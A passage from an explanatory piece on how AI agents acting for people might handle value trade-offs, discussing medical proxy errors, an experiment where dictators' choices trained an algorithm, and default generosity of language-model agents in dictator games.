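Advance care planning also shows that the principal's own choice is not always the right comparison. Someone who is unconscious can't decide, so the alternative to the agent is usually a relative or a doctor. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One participant recalled panicking in his mother's final hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. An agent that is wrong a quarter of the time might be an improvement. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, though, because this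 agent had received the person's stated preferences minutes earlier and no lives were at stake. One participant would have trusted the agent more than a doctor to make the decision, while others wanted a person to have the final say.

### Learning from behaviour

An agent that learns from past choices doesn't need its principal to explain anything, but it copies choices she might not defend. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) examined whether people behave better when they know that an algorithm is learning from them. Each of 161 dictators made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a receiver. An algorithm then used those choices to predict what the dictator would do in a new case, and the researchers paid both players based on that prediction. In some versions, the choices also trained an algorithm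 that would decide for a pair of future participants.

| What the algorithm decided | Share of choices that favoured the dictator |
|---|---|
| One payment for the current pair | 70% |
| The same, plus a payment for a future pair | 71% |
| The same, with the dictator also earning half of what the future dictator gets | 73% |
| The same, but with an even chance of earning half of what the future receiver gets instead | 59% |
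| One payment for the current pair, with an even chance that the two players swap payoffs | 64% |

Dictators became more generous only when they might end up in the receiver's position. Knowing that their choices would affect strangers did not make them noticeably less selfish. Self-interest can't fully explain this, because someone who cared only about their own expected earnings would still have favoured themselves in 80 percent of choices in the fourth version. Klockmann and his co-authors compare the situation to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it. They also suggest that people may have overestimated the chance of ending up worse off.

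Each version had only 30 to 34 dictators. The difference between 73 and 59 percent is still significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the difference between 59 and 64 percent is not.

The algorithm correctly predicted about 82 percent of choices it had not seen. Always predicting the selfish option would have been right about 67 percent of the time, so the algorithm improved on that simple rule by only about 15 percentage points.

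If an agent copied the dictators perfectly, g would be zero and the agent would still favour them in about seven choices out of ten. An agent that learned from the manager's past bonus decisions would likewise continue any habit of underpaying people like Carl. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should give machines explicit ethical rules, because most people don't set a good enough example. Their results also suggest that developers could collect training choices from people who don't know whether they will be the decider or the recipient.

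### Using a shared default

A default works even when the principal has no time to write instructions and there is no history to learn from. If the developer doesn't choose a default deliberately, the agent will still have one. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents that operated websites without any stated values or preferences tended to save money and conform. An office agent with those tendencies might order the cheapest lunch that suits most people, even if one colleague can't eat it.

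A default can also vary in ways its users wouldn't expect. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested language models in dictator games with different standing instructions. Several models were much more generous with detailed instructions than with short, neutral ones, while others, including Claude, barely changed. Unlike people, the models also tended to become more generous as the sum increased, so a gap measured with $10 may be wrong for a $900 bonus pool.

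People can read an explicit default and argue about it before it affects anyone. Its main disadvantage is that any mistake in it affects every open decision. A developer can limit the damage by having the agent ask about the trade-off more often. If that reduced u from 0.5 to 0.1, the shift in the first example would fall from 3.1 points to 0.6.

If the payroll company has managers choose a rule from a list, those who have never thought about the rules might pick the first one. The company should therefore vary the order and check whether the bonuses change.
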